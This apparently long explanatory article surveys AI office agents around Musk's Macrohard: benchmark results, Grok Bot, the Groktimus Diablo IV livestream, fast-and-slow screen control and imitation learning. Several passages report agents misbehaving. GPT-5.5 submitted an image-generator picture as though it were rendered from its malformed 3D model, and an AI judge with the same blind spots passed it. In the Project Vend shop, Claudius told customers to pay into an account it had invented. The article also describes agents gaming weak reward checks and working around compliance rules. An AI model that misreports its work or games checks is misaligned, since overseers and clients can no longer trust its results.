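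For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a loop much like the one in Musk's post. A second agent, the critic, opened the worker's files, took screenshots and compared the result with the client's brief. The worker then revised until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out. The researchers found that workers overrated their own output and that the critic improved the results, but they published no figure for the improvement.

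The researchers also tried an AI judge in place of the human graders, and this experiment is the best available evidence on shared blind spots. The judge inspected the files in real applications, and the researchers tuned it until its pass rate matched the human one on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. So at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed should have failed.

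The researchers attributed this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the workers, especially in operating professional software. GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. To discover this, a judge had to open the 3D file and look at the geometry.

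Even so, the judge may have rejected as much as 88% of GPT-5.5's bad work, close to the nine in ten in the reliability calculation. But nearly all the work was bad, so the bad projects that got through outnumbered the good ones. The same judge would be much more useful with a more capable worker. If it still passed about 12% of bad work and rejected nothing good, it would pass between five and six of Fable 5.2's good projects for every bad one. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the judge's accuracy had already dropped when it moved from older models to newer ones.

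A score of 41.3% on the RLI does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of a software company's work. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to clients or takes a long time to evaluate, which excludes customer service, Musk's first target. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues more generally that the tasks in the RLI and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions. In the salon example, somebody has already worked out what the owner wants before an RLI project begins.

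Agents do about as well on another set of professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with verifiable outcomes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. Gemini's overall score is higher, at 77.4%, which suggests that agents often complete most of the work in tasks they fail. A client who has to find and fix what the agent missed may not save much time.

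### Longer tasks and larger teams

The evaluator METR measures AI models' progress by their time horizon, the length of task that they complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported in November that the horizon on its mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, around August 2027.

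A company needs its staff to succeed more than half the time. Toby Ord proposed in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents might face a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for steps, but uses minutes. On that assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would complete four-hour tasks about 90% of the time and 23-minute tasks about 99% of the time. These rough figures explain how an agent can do impressive work and still need someone to check it.

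The assumption does not hold everywhere. The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as playtesting a real-time game. That failure is a problem for Musk's design, whose testers have to do that kind of work, so much depends on how well agents can operate a program through its screen.

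Large teams of agents have done best on work that is easiest to check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under a single researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and the human proof is long and difficult.

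The project shows that agents can divide a very large technical job and fit the pieces together. But they had help that a software company would not have, from a proof-checking program that accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. This prevents one agent's mistake from spreading unnoticed into another's work. Some ordinary programming can be checked almost as strictly, such as whether a function sorts a list correctly, but no program can determine whether the salon owner will like the new booking page.

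### Agents in charge of a shop

Some trials have tested agents' judgement over a longer period by having them run a small business. In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money over about a month. Claudius let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

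A second phase later that year went better, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and costs. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive still approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, so this looks like another case of a checker with the same weaknesses as the worker. Fixed procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

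In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a similar business, a vending machine, for months of simulated time. The best model made more money on average than a human tester, but every model failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order. Agents rarely recovered. Current models are much stronger, so these failures may be less common now. The trials remain useful because, unlike the RLI, they measured profit over many decisions.

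### Grok Bot

Grok Bot is SpaceXAI's own attempt to have agents do office work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot*, published on 11 August 2026, presented it as a set of "AI teammates" that work around the clock and come back to the user when something needs approval. It opened as a beta for some subscribers, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* gave a starting price of $120 a month. Constellation also thought Grok Bot was probably the first product of xAI's combination with Cursor, an AI code editor company that SpaceX bought that month.

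A user creates one or more Bots, gives each a job and messages them as they would colleagues. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, the Bots work on a cloud computer that keeps their files and logins and has a web browser and a terminal for typed commands. They connect directly to other software where possible and otherwise operate it through the screen. Within SpaceXAI, a sales Bot updated customer records and drafted follow-up messages, while an operations Bot processed invoices. In a small version of Musk's loop, an engineering Bot reproduced a fault in a product's interface, filed a report and handed the repair to a debugging Bot.

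The Bots on an account share their tools, but each has its own memory. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains that a legal Bot may need the history of a dispute and a finance Bot years of accounts, and that mixing the two would make it harder to find what matters. Users often put a "chief of staff" Bot in charge of several specialists. The company set limits of roughly 50 Bots per account and six per group chat, well short of the hundreds in Musk's post.

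Li, a SpaceXAI engineer, describes in *Grok Bot for Engineering* how five engineer Bots act as a layer between Li and the coding agents. The Bots look after different parts of Grok Bot itself, such as the iPhone app or the infrastructure. They start coding agents in the cloud, give them instructions and read their reports. Li could previously manage 15 coding agents by hand, and the five Bots now manage more than 200 at once. This also reduces the coordination problem, since most agents only have to deal with the Bot above them.

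Li's set-up guards against several of the failures in the salon example. A coding agent must supply screenshots from before and after a change, and the Bot sends the work back if they do not match the request. Every 30 minutes, the Bots look for failed tests, security warnings and conflicting edits. A sixth Bot, called Jenny, investigates mistakes, including cases where a Bot settled for less than the real goal. It then updates a shared set of rules and goes through them with each of the other Bots at five every morning, because they would otherwise lose track of complicated instructions.

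Musk's post did not specify who decides whether a result is excellent. In Li's team, a person still makes most of those decisions. The system merges a change by itself only when the automated review is very confident and a mistake would do little damage. Li reviews the rest, and also wrote the guidance on design, code quality and product decisions that the Bots apply.

Li reports building the first version of the iPhone app in three weeks using only Grok Bot, and says a colleague submitted more than 2,000 code changes in a month. Lenny's Newsletter's *How we built Grok Bot in a month* says the whole product went from its first line of code to public launch in seven weeks. The launch date is good evidence of speed, but the number of code changes is weaker evidence because a large change and a corrected typo each count as one. Over 22 working days, 2,000 changes would average about one every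 five minutes, so no person could have examined them all carefully.

Some SpaceXAI employees seem to save time by not checking Grok Bot's work. One salesperson, quoted in the launch announcement, felt two to three times as efficient because the Bot did the job "without me verifying and reviewing". The designers also kept the Bot's computer in the background because they had found that a more prominent view encouraged people to supervise it. Less supervision makes sense for routine work that the Bot has done well many times, but for other work it removes the person most likely to notice that the Bot has misunderstood the goal.

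SpaceXAI, later renamed SpaceXSI, has published its most detailed business figures on customer support, where Musk had wanted to start. SpaceXSI (2026) reported that tickets rose by 175% after its support team merged with Cursor's, and that Grok Bot allowed it to manage without new staff. It estimated that it might otherwise have hired 200 people. Some tickets cost as little as $0.20 to $0.30 to resolve, compared with $1 to $4 with other AI support tools.

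At first, the company let Grok Bot write only internal notes and required a person to approve every action that changed anything. As the results improved, the team began recording and evaluating each run to see where mistakes had started. The figures suggest that agents can take on a large share of support work in a real software company. They do not show that the company could do without its support team, which set up the system and corrected it. The 200 hires are the company's own guess about what would have happened.

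*Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, by an outside user called VelvetShark, describes three failures on the first day of a trial with eight Bots. In one, the cloud computer could not log in to X, which belongs to the same company as Grok Bot. X apparently detected a data-centre address and treated the login as automated. VelvetShark got around this by routing the connection through a home computer. All eight Bots shared one computer, one browser and one set of logins, so a blocked login affected all of them. Musk's plan for testers in virtual machines would work better with a separate machine for each agent.

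### Three people, three days

In September 2026 SpaceXAI set up a public trial close to the idea behind Macrohard. In its invitation to Grok Bot Galaxy, a livestream from 15 to 17 September, the Grok Bot team asked, "Can three people build a company in three days?" Matt Palmer, Lauren Tan and Roshan Sadanani were to start with an idea and a "blank slate", then work through a business plan, choose features and build a product with Grok Bot. Li credits Tan's X account, @poteto, with the 2,000 code changes.

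The plan put people in charge from the start, so it was a test of how much three experienced employees could do with agents. It was also a marketing event. The stream was scheduled for nine and a half hours a day, and guest sessions on using Grok Bot for engineering, sales, support and other jobs took up 14 of the 28.5 hours.

No outcome is documented outside the recordings. *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses* (Sunil, 2026) described the plan four days before the event, and no press report of the result seems to have followed. On the event's website, *Grok Bot Galaxy*, SpaceXAI offers videos of the sessions and of the full days but does not name a product or customer or report any sales. The site also has no breakdown of the work done by the Bots and by the three employees.

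## Operating a computer through its screen

Grok Bot uses the screen only when it can't connect directly to another program. The Macrohard team at xAI started with the screen, reasoning that 80% to 95% of the world's software has a graphical interface. Pohlen wanted the resulting human emulator to work in real time.

The estimate is weaker support for this plan than it sounds. Many programs with a graphical interface also have an API, so an agent limited to APIs would miss much less than 80% of software. The estimate also counts programs, not hours of work. Musk's point about old customer service systems that have no API is more persuasive. Office workers also move information between programs, such as when an employee copies a figure from an email into a spreadsheet, then uploads the spreadsheet to a supplier's website. Even if all of these have APIs, somebody has to connect them and get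 permission for each, whereas the employee can already use them all on one screen.

xAI was trying out emulators internally by early 2026. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*, the engineer Sulaiman Ghori said on a podcast that the company eventually wanted to run up to a million of them at once. He also said that building them for customers was slow, because people forget to mention the small routine steps in their jobs.

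### Scripts that click

Companies were automating on-screen work long before language models could interpret pictures. Their tools, known as robotic process automation (RPA), replay a clerk's clicks and keystrokes from a script. A simple script might click 840 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 310 from the top, because the Save button was there when somebody recorded it. A better one finds the button by the program's internal name for it. Both can break when the software maker redesigns the page or an unexpected window pops up. Law recalls that layout changes, updates and unusual cases made RPA so fragile that a "cottage industry" grew up to maintain it.

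A model that can read the screen looks for the Save button wherever it is, and will probably accept one marked "Save changes". This removes a common cause of breakdowns, but the new failures can be harder to spot. A script usually stops when it cannot find a button, and fails the same way every time, whereas a model that misreads the screen may press a plausible wrong button and carry on. Law warns that agents could work around a complicated interface in ways that break a company's compliance rules without anyone noticing.

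### The screenshot loop

Most agents that operate a computer use a screenshot loop. Suppose that one of them has to enter a supplier's invoice into an accounting program:

1. Ordinary software takes a still picture of the screen and sends it to the model, along with the task and a record of the earlier steps.
2. The model works out how far it has got. The form is open and shows the supplier's name, but the amount is missing.
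3. The model writes a command, such as a click 612 pixels across and 440 down, where it sees the amount field.
4. The software carries out the click and waits for the accounting program to respond.
5. The software takes another picture. The cursor is now blinking in the amount field, so the model writes a command to type the figure, and the loop continues.

One turn of the loop often takes a few seconds, mostly because a large model takes time to process the picture and reason about it. This delay is acceptable for many jobs. The model can spend longer reasoning about a difficult step, and the pictures and commands leave a record that a person can check afterwards. But the model receives no information about the screen between pictures. If the program shows "Payment failed" for two seconds and the agent takes a picture every three, it will miss the message about a third of the time.

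Macrohard seems to have begun with this method. *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters* cites a Business Insider report that contrasted Macrohard's "screenshot-based training approach" with a Tesla project that processed information in real time. *„Macrohard“: Elon Musk announces joint project by xAI and Tesla*, citing the same report, explains that Tesla's team worked with a continuous stream, as its cars do, instead of analysing a still image before each step. If the report is right, the division's main method did not yet suit the real-time goal Pohlen had set.

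### A fast system and a slow one

On 11 March 2026, a few hours after Business Insider published its report, Musk described a joint design that divides the work between two models. Tesla's model handles the screen, "processing and actioning" the past five seconds of video and of keyboard and mouse actions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla and xAI team up on massive new project*. Grok directs it as "the master conductor/navigator with deep understanding of the world" (quoted in Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project*, 2026).

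Musk called Tesla's model System 1 and Grok System 2, terms the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous for quick, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Tesla's model would run on AI4, the computer in Tesla's cars, and Grok would run on xAI's more expensive Nvidia hardware.

The work is split between two models because one large enough to interpret a tax form is too slow to follow a moving pointer. A small model can keep up with the pointer but has much less knowledge of tax, so the large model can set the goals while the small one does the clicking.

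Five seconds of history gives the fast system information that a still picture lacks. The video shows whether a half-open menu is opening or closing. The record of recent actions can show that the system is halfway through dragging a file, or that it has just clicked Pay and should not click again while the program is slow to respond. But five seconds is too short to include an email with the payment terms that the system read a minute ago. Something else has to keep track of the task, and in Musk's design that is presumably Grok.

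Musk said little about what passes between the two models, but according to Knobloch's account of the post, he compared Grok to a much more advanced version of navigation software. A navigation app tells the driver where to turn, and the driver steers and brakes. Similarly, Grok might send an instruction such as "open the March invoices", and the fast system would find the folder, move the pointer and double-click. In the February interview, Musk had told Patel and Collison that Grok would direct physical Optimus robots in a similar way, such as by assigning them tasks in building a factory.

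Musk did not say whether Grok sends the fast system sentences or strings of numbers that only that system can interpret, or how often it sends them. He also did not say whether Grok watches the screen itself or relies on reports from the fast system.

These details matter most when something unexpected happens. Suppose the accounting program displays the message "This looks like a duplicate invoice. Post it anyway?" The fast system could click Yes in a fraction of a second. Grok is better placed to answer, but it may need several seconds. The fast system therefore has to distinguish this window from the dozens it can safely click through, and wait. A wrong click could pay a supplier twice, whereas a missed turn in a car usually adds a few minutes to a trip. Teaching the fast system when to stop and ask may be the hardest part of the design, and Musk's description does not cover it.

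Musk called the combination "the only real-time smart AI system" and wrote that "no other company can yet do this". The public could not see or test the system at the time, and would not see it for almost nine months.

### The self-driving computer

The five-second window and the navigator both fit Musk's February description of the emulator as "a self-driving computer". In the same interview, he said that a Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video and puts out 2 kilobytes of control commands each second, a reduction by a factor of about 750,000. The video runs at 36 pictures a second and the controls update 18 times a second. At the same rates, five seconds of a screen would come to 180 pictures and 90 sets of commands.

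Musk described the task as compressing one stream of data and matching it to another. A self-driving car has to ignore the leaves on roadside trees but notice road signs, traffic lights, pedestrians, and even whether someone in another car is looking at it. It then has to match what it notices to the right movements of the steering wheel and pedals. An emulator would similarly match what matters on a screen to the right mouse movements and keystrokes.

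A screen is in some ways the easier input. An ordinary high-definition screen has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three bytes of colour per pixel and 36 pictures a second, it produces about 224 megabytes a second, roughly a seventh of the car's input. Rain and glare don't affect the picture, and a button looks exactly the same each time the program draws it. Most programs also wait for the user, while a car on a motorway can't stop in its lane while its software decides what to do.

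Choosing what to ignore is harder on a screen, because very small details can matter. A decimal point may take up only four of the screen's two million pixels, yet it distinguishes $1,250.00 from $125,000. Software also varies more than roads, whose signs and lane markings are much the same from one town to the next. Every software maker arranges its menus differently, and a program's rules may not appear on the screen at all.

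The comparison is more useful for explaining how the fast system could work than for predicting when it will be reliable. Collison raised this problem with Musk when they discussed household robots. He said that there had been compelling demonstrations of self-driving ten years earlier, but robotaxi services were only now expanding. Musk replied that Tesla had already spent five or six years on humanoid robots and that much of its work on cars carried over. Reusing that work may well save time, but Tesla's experience with cars also shows how long it can take to turn a demonstration into a product.

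### One command every 56 milliseconds

At 18 hertz, a Tesla issues a command every 56 milliseconds, or 54 commands in the three seconds that a screenshot loop might take to perform one action. Musk gave this rate for cars, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla seems to have published an equivalent figure for the computer-operating model. The car's rate is still useful for estimating what faster control could gain.

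The gain is much smaller than 54 times, because the two methods count different things as one action. In a screenshot loop, "click Save" is a single command. A system that moves the mouse continuously has to guide the pointer to the button first, and half a second of movement takes nine commands at 18 hertz. Reaction time also depends on how long a picture takes to pass through the network. If that takes 200 milliseconds, the system will respond to what was on the screen 200 milliseconds ago, even if it issues a command every 56 milliseconds. That would still be about as quick as a person, who typically needs around a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen.

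The accounting program also takes time to respond. Suppose that entering the invoice takes 40 actions and that the program spends a total of 20 seconds loading pages and saving:

| Method | Time spent acting | Waiting for the program | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot loop, 3 seconds per action | 120 seconds | 20 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Continuous control, half a second per action | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
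| A complete action every 56 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

Continuous control finishes this job 3.5 times as fast as the screenshot loop. If it completed a whole action every 56 milliseconds, which is faster than the car figures imply, it would be just over six times as fast. A screenshot agent could narrow the gap by sending several commands at once when the next steps are predictable, for example to fill in all the fields on a page.

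Ghori said that xAI was aiming for emulators about eight times as fast as a person, and therefore preferred small, fast models to large, slow ones. A clerk might need 80 seconds for the same invoice. An emulator eight times as fast would need 10 seconds, but the accounting program alone takes 20. The target could make sense for work that is mostly typing and clicking, but not when the program itself is slow. xAI could process more invoices by running many emulators at once, but this works for slow agents too.

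### Which office work needs the speed

Most clerical work does not need an action every 56 milliseconds, because a form, a spreadsheet or an email stays on the screen until someone acts on it. Speed matters more when the picture changes during the action, as when an engineer rotates a part in a CAD program until the right face comes into view, or a video editor drags a marker until the cut falls on the beat. In a video meeting, an agent would have to notice that someone had started to speak.

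Real-time control would also help with the software testing in Musk's July 2025 plan, especially for games and animations. Agents failed at playtesting a real-time game, one of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index. Speed therefore matters more for engineering and testing than for customer service, the market Musk wanted to enter first. But a customer on the phone would still notice whether the agent took 140 seconds or 40 to update an account.

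An agent can do some of the visual work by typing commands. In many CAD programs, for example, it can enter a rotation of 30 degrees instead of dragging the part. Agents that are good at writing code will often use commands, because a typed number is exact and repeatable. The fast system is most useful where a program doesn't accept commands, or where the agent has to judge the result by eye while the part is still moving.

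Cost may be a better reason than speed to use two systems in an office. Musk said in his March post that the design would use the expensive Nvidia hardware sparingly. A screenshot loop may call a large model for each of the 40 actions in the invoice job. If a small model could handle the clicking and call Grok only twice, to plan the job and to check the result, the number of expensive calls would fall by 95%. This saving depends on how reliably the small model detects steps it can't handle, because too many extra calls to Grok would erase the saving and too few would let through mistakes that Grok would have prevented.

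### The Diablo IV livestream

The companies first demonstrated real-time control publicly on 1 December 2026, when the SpaceX Super Intelligence account on X streamed Groktimus playing the video game Diablo IV. Players use a mouse and keyboard to steer a character through crowds of monsters and trigger its attacks. The game's maker, Blizzard, has belonged since 2023 to Microsoft, the company that Macrohard's name mocks. Z0RN (2026) reports in *Diablo IV*, an article on the German site XboxDynasty, that the stream used a new season of the game, Tyrael's Gambit, which had started that day.

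The most detailed account is *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The character, also called Groktimus, was at level 41 and fought on Hard difficulty alongside three human players. It moved around the battlefield, used its skills, completed a quest objective called Glints of Hope, and returned to town to collect the reward.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on X that Groktimus uses the same technology as Tesla's self-driving cars and Optimus robots to control a computer "end to end". It takes in streaming video and produces mouse and keyboard actions. According to 量子位, it has to find the monsters on the screen as a human player does, because it does not read the game's memory or use an internal API.

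If Groktimus played as described, it was a real advance on the screenshot loop. As 量子位 points out, a character in this kind of game could die before a slower model finished processing the screenshot. Other computer-use agents had struggled with much easier games. In *Co-work play*, Lim (2026) describes trying to get such agents to play games while interning at Simular, which develops them, and concludes that "they suck", even at Minesweeper. A Minesweeper board stays still while the player thinks, so slow reactions cannot be the whole explanation. Lim argues that intelligence is hardly the bottleneck any more, and that agents need better ways to perceive what is happening and act on it. Tesla's work on cars and robots mostly addresses these two problems.

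The setting makes it difficult to judge how well Groktimus played. Despite its name, Hard is an early difficulty level in Diablo IV, and the three human players may have killed many of the monsters that would otherwise have killed Groktimus. Characters in a new season normally start at level 1, but this character had reached level 41 on the first day, and neither Z0RN nor 量子位 says whether Groktimus had played all of the earlier levels or had help.

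Musk had made larger claims in the weeks before. On 13 October, he said that Digital Optimus could get about halfway through Diablo's campaign by watching the screen, was good at the shooting game Counter-Strike and was learning League of Legends, a team strategy game. BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk* noted that he had shared no video or scores. On 20 November, he said that Tesla's AI had reached the Torment II difficulty in Diablo while running on an AI4 computer. 瓦砾村夫's *马斯克：特斯拉AI在AI4芯片上可以打到暗黑破坏神折磨II了* (2026) explained that monsters at this level have far more health and do far more damage, while characters lose much of their armour and resistance, so players need good equipment and sound decisions to make steady progress.

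The stream did not show play at that level. This does not contradict Musk's claim, because a new character has to become much stronger before it can survive in Torment. He had also lowered expectations on 29 November, when he said he would use an early test version to try a druid built around the Trample skill, and that the result might be embarrassing.

### Who pressed the keys

During the stream, a panel beside the game displayed the inputs as they arrived. At one point in a fight, it showed the R key, the right mouse button and a pointer position of 959, 317. Sceptics cited by 量子位 objected that this proved only that some input had reached the game, which could have come from a background script or a person with a keyboard. Some viewers on a South Korean forum thought a person had briefly taken over partway through.

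Musk's own record with the game may have encouraged these suspicions. Outlook Respawn reports that in early 2025 he admitted to account boosting, or having other people play on an account to advance it, in Diablo IV and Path of Exile 2. This gives viewers a reason to ask for more than a livestream, although it isn't evidence about Groktimus itself.

Neither Z0RN nor 量子位 reports a reply from SpaceX or Tesla. Elluswamy's explanation comes closest to one, but it describes how the model works in general and cannot establish who controlled the character at a particular moment. 함 reported that foreign media had said technical verification was needed.

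A short takeover would not mean the rest of the demonstration was fake. Companies have long tested self-driving cars with a safety driver who can take the wheel, and people judge the cars partly by how rarely the driver has to. If SpaceX or Tesla staff did step in, it would help to know how often and why. Freeing a stuck character once in several hours would matter little, but stepping in during every difficult fight would mean a person was doing the hardest part.

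An independent test could settle most of this. The testers would choose the game, supply the computer, and record every picture the model receives and every command it sends. If the AI4 computer were in the same room with no outside connection, nobody could play for it remotely. The game would have to run offline, which rules out Diablo IV, but many other action games would work.

### Was Grok playing too?

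Disconnecting the AI4 computer would also show how well Groktimus could play without Grok, which would normally run in a data centre. The public evidence from the stream does not show whether Grok took part. 量子位 writes that Grok planned tactics and chose the character's skills and equipment, but cites no source. Its description of the two systems nearly matches Musk's March post, including the five seconds of video and the "master conductor/navigator". 量子位 may therefore have applied the old plan to the new model. Z0RN attributes Grok's planning role only to unspecified reports.

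Elluswamy's phrase "end to end" is also ambiguous. Engineers use it for a neural network that learns the whole path from input to output, with no hand-written rules in between. It could describe a single Tesla model that turns video into mouse and keyboard actions without Grok, or the fast system in Musk's design, which also takes instructions from Grok. In his claim of 20 November, Musk mentioned only Tesla's AI on the AI4 computer, which suggests that this part could play well by itself, though it does not rule out a planner running elsewhere.

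The name Groktimus suggests that both teams contributed, and xAI had its own gaming project. Outlook Respawn, citing Business Insider, describes a room at xAI devoted to training Grok to play League of Legends. The goal was to reach Challenger, the highest rank. But the SpaceX team could have helped build or train Groktimus even if Grok gave no instructions during the stream.

This matters more for Macrohard than for Diablo. The game marks the next objective on a map, and a well-trained model might get far by following the marker and attacking whatever appears. If Groktimus played without Grok, the stream tested only the fast system, and the link between the two models, on which Musk's office worker depends, is still untested in public.

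### What Diablo leaves out

Diablo is a demanding test of perception and control. A model that can spot a dangerous monster on a crowded screen and aim at it while moving should be able to drag a file into a folder or notice a warning that disappears after two seconds. Like an office agent, the model also has to keep going without a person telling it what to press next.

But the game tolerates more errors than an office could. At 18 commands a second, Groktimus issues 64,800 commands in an hour of play. If one in a hundred is wrong, it makes 648 mistakes, most of which lead only to a missed attack or a step in the wrong direction. Even a character that dies can return to the fight. An agent that entered one in a hundred bank account numbers wrongly would soon lose its employer's trust, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

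A player can also do well in Diablo while ignoring most of the text on the screen. In an invoice, the text matters most, and the layout mainly helps people find it. Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a long table accurately or notice that a contract and an email give different dates.

The game displays clear goals and confirms when the player has reached them. A new clerk gets no such prompts to explain what a manager meant, or that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. Office work may also involve a dozen programs in an afternoon, so the agent has to remember what it read in one window while working in another, long after the fast system's five seconds have passed.

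Tesla intends to go beyond games. BriefTea mentions a Tesla job advert for agents that browse the web and use professional applications. A test in which Groktimus processed a hundred invoices in an accounting program it had never used, with published counts of its mistakes and of the times a person stepped in, would be much better evidence for Macrohard than more Diablo. Musk has described a different next step. According to 量子位, he expects a physical Optimus robot to sit at a computer and play games in 2027. The robot would also have to control its fingers on a keyboard, which an emulator inside a computer does not have to do.

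## Learning from recordings of people at work

Through imitation learning, an agent can learn to use office software by copying people who already use it. A program on a clerk's computer records the screen and every mouse movement, click and keystroke, and a model learns from these recordings to predict what the clerk will do next. This method could ease the problem Ghori described at xAI, because recordings include the small routine steps that people forget to mention.

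### Predicting the next action

A recording is a long list of pairs. Each pair joins an observation *o*, which is what the screen showed, to an action *a*, which is what the person did:

*D* = {(*o*₁, *a*₁), (*o*₂, *a*₂), …, (*o*ₙ, *a*ₙ)}

The model's policy, written π, gives a probability to every possible next action, based on the screens so far. Training adjusts the model to make the following sum, taken over every step *t*, as small as possible:

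loss = −Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

Suppose the clerk clicked Save. If the model had given that click a probability of 90%, the step adds 0.1 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.7, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so the loss is large when the model treats something the clerk did as nearly impossible. Language models learn the same way, except that they predict the next fragment of text.

Pohlen had worked on this method at Google DeepMind four years before he took charge of Macrohard. He co-wrote *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022). The team paid 77 people to perform 104 small browser tasks, from clicking a button to filling in a flight booking, and collected 2.4 million demonstrations, or about 6,300 hours. An earlier project had gathered only 17 hours, and agents trained to imitate those recordings solved 5% more tasks than an agent acting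 at random. The DeepMind agent matched the average human score, and its results kept improving as the researchers added data.

The average demonstration lasted less than ten seconds, though, and few office tasks are that short. The researchers also combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries a task repeatedly and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. Agents trained with only one of the two methods did much worse.

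### Why imitation drifts

Imitation works best on screens like those in the recordings. If an agent entering an invoice clicks the wrong supplier, it may open a page that no clerk visited during the recordings. With no example to follow, the agent is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it to an even less familiar page.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed that if a model trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε on the screens the expert reaches, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average in a job of *T* actions. Doubling the length of the job can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result.

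The table below assumes that the agent makes one mistake per 1,000 actions on familiar screens. The third column also assumes that every action after the first mistake is wrong.

| Actions in the job | Average mistakes if the agent recovers at once | Average mistakes if it never recovers | Upper limit, *T*²ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

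Jobs vary widely around these averages. An agent that never recovers from a mistake still completes about 90% of the 100-action jobs without making any, but makes about 50 mistakes in each of the others. A demonstration of one successful run would not show this difference.

*T*²ε is a worst case. In much office software, an agent can often use a Back or Undo button to return to a familiar screen after a mistake. More recently, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that, with the logarithmic loss given above, the number of recordings needed does not have to grow with the length of the job. The rough reason is that a recording of 400 actions has four times as many examples as one of 100, so the error rate per action can be lower. But this result assumes that the model can represent what the expert does and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas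 two clerks may well enter the same invoice in different ways.

### Corrections and practice

One remedy is to let the agent make mistakes and have a person correct them. In DAgger, a method proposed by Ross and colleagues, the agent attempts the job and an expert supplies the right action for each screen it reaches. The researchers add these screens and actions to the data, retrain the model and repeat. The recordings now include the wrong supplier's page, with the instruction to press Back. If the expert can recover from a wrong step fairly quickly, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the job instead of its square.

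The disadvantage of having experts review an agent's mistakes is the time it takes. An accountant who enters invoices anyway can be recorded with little extra effort, but one who reviews an agent's mistakes has to stop other work. The accountant also has to judge screens out of context, which is harder than doing the job normally.

Agents can practise more cheaply in virtual machines. The operator copies a computer with the accounting program open, lets the agent enter an invoice, and has ordinary software compare the ledger with the correct entry. If the supplier, amount and date match, the agent gets a reward. Agents can practise in thousands of copies at once, and no real money moves when they send a payment.

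This works well only if the software can check what matters. An agent that enters the right amount but deletes an older invoice would still earn its reward unless the check covers the rest of the ledger. Customer service, Musk's first market, is harder to score than bookkeeping. Software can confirm that a refund went through, but it can't easily check whether the customer was entitled to it or will come back.

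### Working out the actions from video

Recording people is slow and expensive. The internet has millions of hours of screen video, but the videos don't list the keys and clicks. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a second model to infer the missing actions. They used Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools.

Contractors first played the game while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates each action from the video frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting the player's next action, which requires some idea of the player's intentions. Similarly, if the letter K appears in a text box on an office screen, somebody probably pressed K.

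The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. It then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video, which the researchers used to train a second model by ordinary imitation. Later experiments suggested that as little as 100 hours of contractor recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the labelling model.

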